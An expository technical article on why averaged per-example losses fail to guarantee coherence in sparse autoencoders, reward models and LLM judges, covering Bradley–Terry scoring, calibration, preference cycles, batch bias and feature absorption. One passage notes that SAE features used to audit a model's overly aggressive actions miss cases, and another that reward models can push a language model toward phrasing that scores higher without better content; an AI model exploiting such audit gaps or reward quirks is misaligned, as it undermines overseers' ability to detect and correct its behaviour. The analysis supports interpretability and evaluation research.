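# Per-example losses and population-level consistency in learned features, reward models and judge models

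## Losses on single examples and what coherence means

A loss is a number that measures how far a machine-learning model's output falls short of what its designers want, and training adjusts the model to reduce this number. Most losses apply to one example or one labelled comparison at a time, and the training procedure averages them. Users of the trained model often also depend on coherence, which means that its outputs on related inputs agree with one another, but an average of these losses contains no term for coherence.

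The gap appears in three components of current AI systems. Sparse autoencoders translate a language model's internal states into a list of concepts that researchers can read. Reward models score a language model's responses, and these scores guide much of the language model's later training. Judge models are language models that grade the output of other models.

### Averages, batches and seeds

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $\ell(\theta; z)$ be the loss on a single example $z$. Given $N$ training examples, training lowers the average

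$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

The $N$ examples are a sample from the population, which is all the inputs the system will have to handle. Developers hope that if the average loss is low on the sample, it will also be low on the rest.

Going through all the data before every small adjustment would be slow, so each training step uses a batch, a set of examples (often hundreds or thousands) that the computer processes together. The step computes the average loss over the batch and moves $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers it. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, each example contributes the same push regardless of what else is in the batch. Processing examples together therefore does not guarantee that they are compared. They influence one another only indirectly, through the parameters they share, unless the loss includes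 a term that depends on several of them jointly.

Training also involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the examples usually come in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, so changing it gives another training run on the same data with the same architecture.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation is a long list of numbers, and single entries in the list rarely have one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, write the standard design as an encoder followed by a decoder:

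$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. The vector $f$ has one entry per latent, and there are many more latents than numbers in $x$. The function $\phi$ sets most of those entries to zero. Each latent has a strength, its entry in $f$, and a direction, its column in $W_d$. The loss for one activation is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda R(f),$$

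where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and $R$ is a penalty that keeps $f$ sparse. Without some limit on sparsity, a network with so many latents could copy its input through and the dictionary would explain nothing.

The older choice for $R$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths of the active latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that this penalty makes the strengths in an SAE systematically too low. Suppose there is one latent, its direction has length one, and the strength that reconstructs $x$ best is $a$. The part of the loss that depends on $f$ is then $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ (provided $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$). With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.5.

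TopK avoids the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the $k$ strongest latents for each activation, set the rest to zero, and trained on reconstruction error alone. This lets the researcher choose the exact number of active latents. However, latents can go dead, meaning they stop activating entirely, and up to 90% did in runs without countermeasures. With a different initialization and an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to reconstruct, 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

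Both methods impose sparsity on each activation separately. Gao and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how little this guarantees. An infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct activations perfectly and be as sparse as possible, but it would be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### Reward models

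A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common construction, a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns its final internal state into that score. The layer starts from random weights, which is one way the random seed affects the reward model.

The training data are comparisons. A person, or sometimes another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

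$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison that $y_w$ won is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

When both items in a pair have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if the winner trails by two. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still calls this loss the default objective for learning from pairwise preferences. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses, the loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it.

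*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a reward model trained on examples that share a batch, with no loss term that compares them with one another. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons from a prompt in the same training step stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once. The loss was still an average of separate pairwise losses, so the grouping changed when each comparison influenced training but not which response it favoured.

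### Judge models

A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare other models' outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the two basic formats. In single answer grading, the prompt contains one answer and the judge returns a score. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. For questions with a known solution, the prompt can include that solution as a reference.

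The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 20 models need 190 comparisons per question but only 20 grades. Zheng and colleagues warn, however, that grades can miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

A judge model ordinarily makes each grade or comparison in a separate call and carries nothing over to the next. It may not have been trained with a loss for judging at all. GPT-4, the strongest judge in those early experiments, was a general-purpose model following grading instructions. In such cases, the model judges examples one at a time because of how people query it.

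### What users rely on

For an SAE, the ideal is one latent per feature, where a feature is a concept or property that the studied language model represents. This has to hold across inputs. A latent for "starts with S" should be active on every word that starts with S, whereas in practice it may stay silent on "short" because a latent for that particular word has taken over its part (feature absorption). It should also hold across training runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this exact: two dictionaries from independent runs on the same data are equivalent if every direction $a_i$ in one has a partner $a'_{\pi(i)}$ in the other with

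$$a_i = c_i \, a'_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching and $c_i$ is a non-zero number. Differences in numbering and scale are harmless, then, and all others count. Coherence across inputs and coherence across runs can come apart. Two runs could agree perfectly on a latent with the same holes in it, or each could produce a tidy dictionary that divides up the concepts differently.

This matters most in audits. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reported experimenting with SAE features as practical tools to investigate the model's behaviour, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes "transgressive action" features in its analysis of overly aggressive actions. An auditor who labels a latent this way would like to infer that the concept is absent when the latent doesn't fire, but that inference is unreliable if the latent misses some examples of the concept.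 If the dictionary changes with the seed, researchers must also relabel the latents after each retraining. Song and colleagues add that outsiders cannot check the data when an SAE is trained on private data, so a feature that recurs across runs gives them some reason to think it is more than an accident of one initialization.

Users of a reward model want its scores to be comparable. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the narrowest kind of comparison, between responses to one prompt. Comparing scores across prompts requires more. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry model applies only to directly comparable items, so in principle each prompt has its own scoring function, and a reward model merges all of these into one network. Keeping only the responses that score above a fixed threshold, whatever the prompt,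 assumes that the merged scores share a scale. Scores should also stay consistent when the input is reworded, but *reWordBench* (2025) found that the performance of leading reward models drops substantially under changes to the input that preserve its meaning or the correct ranking.

In the InstructGPT work, the language model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to increase that score. If one phrasing scores higher than another with the same content, this training can push the language model towards the higher-scoring phrasing. Some inconsistency could be acceptable if the reward model only ranked a fixed set of responses.

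Users of a judge model want its verdicts to form a ranking. This requires the verdicts to be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a violation when A beats B and B beats C, but C either beats A (a preference cycle) or ties with A. It also counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

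The rule about ties is more debatable than the rule about wins. Suppose a judge's underlying scores for three answers are 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and it declares a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 0.5. It will report two ties and one win, which breaks the rule even though the scores rank the answers consistently. A violation may therefore result from coarse verdicts rather than inconsistent scores.

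A judge should also reach the same verdict when the two responses are swapped, so that $C(A,B) = -C(B,A)$. Judges often violate this condition through position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. When a judge gives both grades and comparisons, Wang and colleagues also ask that the two agree, so that the response with the higher grade wins the direct comparison.

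Leaderboards depend directly on these properties. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two current examples. GDPval-AA v2.1 has a panel of judge models compare submissions on 220 professional tasks and converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. AA-Briefcase v1.1 similarly rates work on long office projects, combining pairwise verdicts on analysis and presentation with pass-or-fail checks. Laboratories publish such ratings. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on both benchmarks.

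Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, since the expected result again depends only on the difference between two numbers. Fitting them always produces ratings, even when the verdicts don't form a consistent ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, all three get the same rating, and the leaderboard looks the same as it would for three equally good models. Faulty verdicts can also change the order of the models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared judge verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, and found that the raw verdicts can distort the ranking from human votes.

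### Incoherence from training and incoherence between calls

Some incoherence is already in the parameters when training ends. A trained SAE is a fixed function, so the same activation always yields the same latents. If the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", repeating the query will not change that. Differences between seeds also come from training, although they become visible only when someone trains a second dictionary. A reward model is also a fixed function and computes its score in a single pass, so a difference in score between two paraphrases comes from what the model has learned.

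Incoherence can also arise between calls to a trained model. A judge that samples its output at random can return different verdicts on an identical prompt. Even without sampling, putting A before B gives the judge a different input from putting B before A, and neither call has access to the other's result. Users can address this kind of incoherence without changing the model's parameters. Zheng and colleagues call the judge twice with the order swapped and declare a win only if the same answer wins both times. Wang and colleagues add up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over the two orders and choose the outcome with the highest total, so the combined verdict cannot depend on the order.

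The distinction between the two concerns where a repair is possible more than what causes the problem. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or the left-to-right architecture of language models, in which case it would originate well before any call. A reward model is somewhere in between, because its sensitivity to wording is learned, but a user could make extra calls and average its scores over several paraphrases. Extra calls help much less with an SAE, and most repairs have to change the training or the dictionary itself.

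## When averaged losses give coherence and when they do not

Minimizing an average of single-example losses can produce coherence even when the loss has no term that rewards it. For many common losses, the predictor that minimizes the average over the whole population matches the truth. The truth about related inputs is usually consistent, so a model that reached this minimum would give coherent outputs even though training never compared two of them. However, real training stops short of the minimum, and sometimes the solution with the lowest loss isn't the truth.

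### Calibration from separate predictions

Calibration, which can't be checked from a single case, is a well-studied property that can arise this way. A model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 40% of the cases to which it assigns a 40% probability, and the same holds for the other probabilities it gives.

Take an event with true probability $q$ and a model that predicts $p$. The log loss is $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it does not, so the expected loss is

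$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative below $q$ and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore smallest at $p = q$. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. The Bradley–Terry loss is the log loss applied to the winner of a comparison, so minimising it moves the predicted win rate towards the true one.

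*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this argument covers only the best of all possible predictors, while training searches a limited class. Its counterexample uses logistic regression. Half the cases are "no", with $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives about 79% at $x = 0.9$, where the true probability is 50%. A model that ignored $x$ and always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

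Błasiok and colleagues also show that a predictor is calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected proper loss. For example, if the cases rated 70% come true only 60% of the time, replacing every 70% with 60% lowers the loss. They also prove an approximate version. For squared error, if the best smooth adjustment to the outputs would lower the loss by 0.01, a standard measure of calibration error is at most 0.1. A deep network, unlike logistic regression, can represent such an adjustment in its own layers, so thorough training should leave little to gain from one. They offer this as a likely but unproven explanation of why large networks are often calibrated. The condition concerns the population loss rather than the training loss. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost exactly and were still poorly calibrated on new images.

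Calibration can extend to groupings that are not part of the loss. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, and their loss does not group "Paris" with "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. According to the paper's theory, this requires a model to predict, before its first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. Writing out reasoning before the answer broke the calibration, and so did instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

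Other properties of whole texts do not follow from the per-token loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines whether the entropy of a model's generated text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, equals the model's log loss. The model is trained on predictions that follow real text, but when it generates text, each prediction follows its own earlier tokens. Errors therefore accumulate, and the entropy per step can diverge from the loss as the text grows.

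Calibration is also a weak form of coherence. A model can assign a probability of 60% to one wording of a question and 80% to another and still be calibrated, as long as its errors cancel out within each group of cases given the same probability.

### Rankings from separate comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model offers a stronger guarantee if each response really has a score and the comparisons follow the model. The log-odds of a win, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, then equal the difference between the two scores, so the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to the log-odds for A over C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each result has log-odds of about 1. A must then beat C with log-odds of about 2, or 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

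Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that if the comparisons are connected, meaning a chain of them links any two responses, then scores that reproduce every win rate exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. These scores are unique up to an added constant. When both conditions hold, a sum of separate pairwise losses is enough to recover the whole ranking.

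If the responses fall into two groups and no response in one is compared with any in the other, the overall ranking is undefined because the data do not determine how the groups rank relative to each other. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) notes that when pairs are chosen at random among $n$ items, each pair should be chosen with probability at least of order $(\log n)/n$. For 1,000 responses, that means comparing each with roughly seven others.

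The pattern of comparisons also affects accuracy. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the score difference between two items partly by the effective resistance between them. If each comparison is treated as an electrical resistor, this resistance is low between items joined by many short chains of comparisons and high between items joined only by one long chain. The lower the resistance, the more accurately the data determine the score difference. The bound also includes a term that depends on how well connected the whole set of comparisons is.

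### Four routes to failure

These guarantees depend on three conditions, each of which can fail: the coherent solution must be the only one with the lowest loss, the targets must agree with one another, and the model must be accurate enough that its remaining errors don't matter.

The incoherent solution may have a lower loss. For example, when the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the SAE uses only the latent for "short" instead of both. In an idealized case with two latents, Jin and colleagues prove that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour the incoherent solution when reconstruction is equally good. More data and longer training don't help here, because they bring the SAE closer to the incoherent minimum. A remedy has to change the objective and accept a higher value of the original one.

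Several solutions may have the same average loss. If the better response in every training comparison is also the longer one, a reward model that scores length fits the data as well as one that scores quality. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which one it returns. The team trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only such choices. Held-out performance stayed the same, but results varied between runs on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe particular behaviours.

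D'Amour and colleagues contrast such ties with cases where the training data reward the wrong behaviour, in which identically trained models should share the same defect. Retraining with new seeds can therefore help distinguish the two cases. If the defect appears in every run, that suggests incoherent models achieve a lower loss than coherent ones. If it appears only in some runs, the losses may be tied. The difference matters for remedies, because enforcing coherence need not reduce held-out performance when the losses are tied.

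The targets may contradict one another, most plainly in a preference cycle, but also when the majorities form a consistent ranking. In an example from Xing, with numbers added, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The majorities rank A first, but the win rates are inconsistent with a single set of scores, because if A is stronger than B, A should beat C more often than B does. When all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0, so B comes first. The fit matches each item's total wins, and B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. A model with one score per response has to be coherent, so contradictory targets show up as errors in its scores. A model that judges each pair freely could match all three win rates, but then no set of scores would reproduce its outputs. Human votes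 raise the same problem. Xing's test on Chatbot Arena data rejected the hypothesis that any single set of scores generated the votes.

Finally, nothing may link related queries. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge model gets each pairwise verdict right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The verdicts form a cycle if only the verdict on A against C is wrong, or if only that verdict is right:

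$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09.$$

So 9% of triples are cyclic. For accuracy $p$ the formula simplifies to $p(1-p)$, which gives about 1% at 99% accuracy and 25% for a judge that picks at random. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so a judge with 90% accuracy on every pair would produce about 11 cyclic triples.

This calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. A judge that gave each response one noisy score and then compared the scores would never produce a cycle, however often it was wrong. In the worst case, a judge would be wrong only on A against C in 10% of triples, and wrong on both of the other pairs in another 10%. Each pair would still have 90% accuracy, but 20% of triples would be cyclic. The average error limits how much incoherence is possible, and perfect accuracy would rule it out, but within that limit the average does not distinguish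 a judge with no cycles from one with many.

### Objectives that couple examples

One response to these failures is to put coherence into the loss. This often changes the kind of objective. Li and Wu (2026), in *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee*, call an objective separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one example. The average loss $L(\theta)$ is of this kind. A non-separable objective has the form

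$$L(\theta) = F\big(\phi(\theta; z_1), \ldots, \phi(\theta; z_N)\big),$$

where $\phi(\theta; z_i)$ is the model's output on example $z_i$ and $F$ combines all the outputs in a way that does not break up into such a sum.

Each term in a summed loss can involve more than one response. The Bradley–Terry loss compares two responses, and the total is a sum over comparisons. Likewise, a penalty for scoring two paraphrases differently is a sum over pairs, and training can treat each pair as one example. An objective is harder to split into separate terms when it applies a nonlinear function, such as a square root or a logarithm, to an average over many examples.

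For a separable objective, the gradient on a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, so its noise averages out over many steps. *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (Yang, 2022) explains why this fails when a non-linear function is applied to an average over other examples. The average of the function's values on many batches generally differs from its value on the average of those batches. Li and Wu stress that this bias is separate from sampling noise, since evaluating $F$ on a batch changes the objective itself.

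Suppose a penalty uses the root-mean-square strength of an SAE latent that fires with strength 1 on a fraction $p$ of tokens. The population value of this root mean square is $\sqrt{p}$. In a batch of $B$ tokens where the latent fires $K$ times, the value is $\sqrt{K/B}$. Since $K/B$ averages to $p$ across batches, the mean square is unbiased. But the root mean square is too low on average, because an extra firing raises the square root less than a missing one lowers it.

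Jin and colleagues used a batch size of $B = 2048$ for a penalty built on norms of this kind. At that size, a latent that fires on one token in 2,000 ($p = 1/2000$) does not fire at all in about 36% of batches, fires once in 37% and fires more than once in 27%. Its batch value is on average about 22% below the population value. A latent that fires on one token in 20 fires about 102 times per batch, and its shortfall is only about 0.1%. The penalty is therefore too weak on rare latents and almost correct on common ones. More training steps do not correct this imbalance. A larger batch does, but it would need about 200,000 tokens to make the rare latent's value as accurate as the common one's.

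*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) finds the same problem in VICReg, a method that learns image representations without labels and penalizes features whose standard deviation across a batch is too small. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/B$. The part that comes from the square root in the standard deviation is inherent, but a better estimator removes the part that comes from a quadratic penalty. Coupling examples does not always cause bias, though. A batch can estimate a contrastive objective without bias if the objective is defined to compare each example with a fixed number of others. Yang's warning applies to the version that compares each example with all the others in the dataset.

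Bias also arises when batches do not resemble the population, as happened in the training of mixture-of-experts language models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A load-balancing loss discourages uneven use of the experts. With $N_E$ experts, the loss is $N_E \sum_i f_i p_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the router's average probability for that expert. If a corpus is half code and half literature, and one of two experts handles all the code while the other handles all the literature, the loss over the whole corpus is 1, its value for perfect balance. In a batch of only code or only literature, it is 2. Training on small batches can therefore penalize specialization that the population-level loss would not.

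In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a model with 3.4 billion parameters by computing the shares over 512 sequences instead of 4. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 8.17 to 8.04, and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose from 41.6 to 43.5. Experts also began to specialize by domain. In a control run, the team used the same number of tokens as in the small batches but drew them at random from the large batch. Perplexity was again 8.04, so nearly all of the gain came from the mix of texts rather than the number of tokens. Sharing the counts between processors added less than 3% to training time under suitable settings.

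When large batches are impractical, training can use stored outputs from the rest of the dataset. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) compares this approach with ordinary batches for penalties that spread out image representations. With small batches, the gradient of the penalty could point against the full-dataset gradient. Freshly stored outputs gave the exact gradient, but accuracy fell as the model changed, especially early in training. Even an exact gradient gives rare classes little influence, because the full-dataset objective weights each class by its number of examples unless the designers reweight it.

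## Why sparse dictionaries split and absorb features

Splitting and absorption arise when features form a hierarchy. For example, the feature "is the word 'short'" is a child of the feature "starts with S", because every occurrence of "short" starts with S and so do many other words. If a dictionary has a separate latent for each feature, active exactly when that feature is present, both latents must activate on "short", and a sparsity limit discourages every extra activation.

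In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. This need not be a problem, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them. In feature absorption, which they identified and named, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some words it should cover. For example, the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short".

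### The first-letter experiments

First letters suit this kind of test because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, and hundreds of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for it. They gave the model spelling examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activation. They used the probe as the reference for whether the activation contained the letter.

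No SAE matched the probes. In one SAE, latent 6510 detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are right with the share of cases it finds). It did not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, did. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After removing the part of its direction that lay along the probe, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was relying on this absorbed component to spell the word.

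To measure how common this is, the team first identified the main latents for each letter. They added latents one at a time to a small classifier and counted each new one as a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the main latents activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe (cosine similarity above 0.025) and clearly affected the model's answer more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

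Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including ones trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Sparsity also changed the type of error. With few active latents, the letter detectors rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones, and with many active latents the reverse was true. The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because the metric doesn't count words on which the main latent fires weakly or words that several latents absorb together. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the spelling information to a later token.

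### Current measurements

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list absorption and splitting among the failure modes of SAEs. The usual way to measure them is now a benchmark suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*. Its absorption score works at every layer, because it replaces the intervention on the model with geometry. Let $a_i$ be the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ its direction and $p$ the direction of the probe. For a word on which the main latents supply too little of the letter's direction, the score is

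$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

If the main latents contribute 0.6 and other latents 0.4, the word scores 0.4. Other words score zero, and the metric averages the scores over all words that the probe classifies correctly. This captures partial absorption but is more permissive. Under the default settings, any other latent with a positive contribution along the probe can count as absorbing, so small accidental overlaps can add to the score.

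Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Absorption fell as the number of active latents rose. It increased as dictionaries widened from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, although only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes. They trained every SAE on the same amount of data, so undertraining of the larger dictionaries may explain part of this increase.

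Jin and colleagues produced more recent scores by running the SAEBench code on dictionaries with 100 active latents per token. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

| Language model | Layer | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.268 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.133 | 0.109 |
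| Llama-3-8B | 20 | – | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | – | 0.007 |

The BatchTopK score for layer 12 is an average over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.024. The defect was of similar size in every run, which suggests that the objective favours it. Doubling the training data to a billion tokens did not help (TopK scored 0.299 and BatchTopK 0.215). Splitting was much rarer. The layer-12 BatchTopK dictionaries used about 1.1 main latents per letter, so a researcher would usually find a single "starts with S" latent and have no obvious reason to distrust it.

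These numbers are rough. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores between 24% and 36% for SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2-2B, with spreads of around 20 percentage points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, omits the absorption score because it measures one specific failure rather than general quality. The near-zero score on Qwen3-8B covers only first letters, so absorption could still occur in other hierarchies in that model.

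### What absorption saves

Jin and colleagues' proof that the L1 penalty and TopK both favour absorption uses two latents whose ideal directions have length one and are at right angles. The parent has strength $z_1$. On some tokens it occurs alone, and on others it occurs with a child component of strength $z_2$. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the parent the child's latent takes over on those shared tokens:

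| Latent | No absorption | Absorption of degree $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $z_1$ | $(1-\alpha)z_1$ |
| Child | $z_2$ | $\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$ |

(In the paper's separate formula for the child latent's direction, $\alpha$ runs the opposite way. The proof uses the activations shown here.)

The square root comes from Pythagoras. The child's latent now has to supply $\alpha z_1$ in one direction and $z_2$ at right angles to it, and it does so with a single arrow along the diagonal. A diagonal is shorter than the two sides together, so

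$$\alpha z_1 + z_2 > \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2},$$

and the L1 penalty, which adds up strengths, is lower with absorption than without it.

Suppose the parent occurs alone on 900 tokens with strength 1, and on 100 more tokens it occurs, again with strength 1, alongside a child component of 0.5. On each shared token, the ideal dictionary pays 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while full absorption costs $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$. Over all 1,000 tokens:

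| Degree of absorption | L1 total | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1,020.7 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,011.8 | 1,000 |

The L1 total falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so gradient descent can move toward absorption from the start. The number of activations drops only when absorption is complete and the parent's latent stops firing on the shared tokens. The TopK half of the proof is therefore weaker, because it compares only the two endpoints and the activation count doesn't fall between them. A TopK dictionary always keeps $k$ latents, so absorption doesn't reduce the number it uses. Instead, absorption frees 100 places that can go to other features and lower the reconstruction error.

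Splitting follows from the same arithmetic. Every word that starts with L starts with either a capital or a lower-case L, so if the latents for those two cases each absorb the general "starts with L" feature, a general latent would have no tokens left to fire on.

An earlier proof by Chanin and colleagues gives a larger saving. The proof allows the child latent's direction to grow longer as it absorbs the parent, so the latent's strength stays at 0.5 and the L1 total in the example drops to 950. But longer directions reduce an L1 penalty even without absorption, which is why SAE training commonly fixes their length. The saving of 38.2 under Jin and colleagues' assumptions is therefore the fairer figure.

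Neither proof shows that training arrives at the absorbed solution, since both compare dictionaries of a chosen form. Toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues give some evidence that it can. They built artificial activations from four features and trained an SAE with four latents and a very weak L1 penalty (a coefficient of 0.00003). When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the two unrelated features.

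### When the strengths vary

The proof assumes equal reconstruction, which is a strong condition for full absorption. A latent has one direction, so it can only contribute the parent and child features in a fixed ratio. In the example, the ratio is 2 to 1 on every shared token. If the parent's strength varies while the child's does not, the child's latent alone can't reproduce all the activations.

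Partial absorption can still reconstruct the shared tokens exactly. Suppose the parent's strength on the 100 shared tokens is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.4. The child's latent can supply 0.6 of the parent each time, and the parent's latent adds the rest, which is 0.4 on average. The average L1 norm per shared token is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.5^2} + 0.4 \approx 1.181$, which gives an L1 total of 1,018.1. This is a reduction of 31.9, compared with the original reduction of 38.2. In general, exact reconstruction allows absorption up to the lowest ratio of parent to child in the data.

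Chanin and colleagues saw this pattern in their toy model when they held the child's strength at 1 and varied the parent's. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1.00 and at 0.12 when it was 0.90, so the child's latent was supplying about 0.78 of the parent in both cases. When the parent's strength was 0.75, below that amount, its latent didn't fire. The effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy. Even with the child occurring alone 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone but at only 0.67 when both were present.

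For TopK, variation removes the guarantee, because partial absorption leaves both latents active and frees no places. The SAE can still switch off the parent's latent, which adds some error. With the strengths above and the child latent's direction fixed at 2 to 1, the mean squared error is about 0.011 per shared token, compared with 0.25 if the child component is omitted altogether. Absorption reduces the total error if the freed place lowers the error elsewhere by more than 0.011. So the lemma's conclusion is likely to hold under TopK, but as a trade-off that depends on the data rather than a strict preference.

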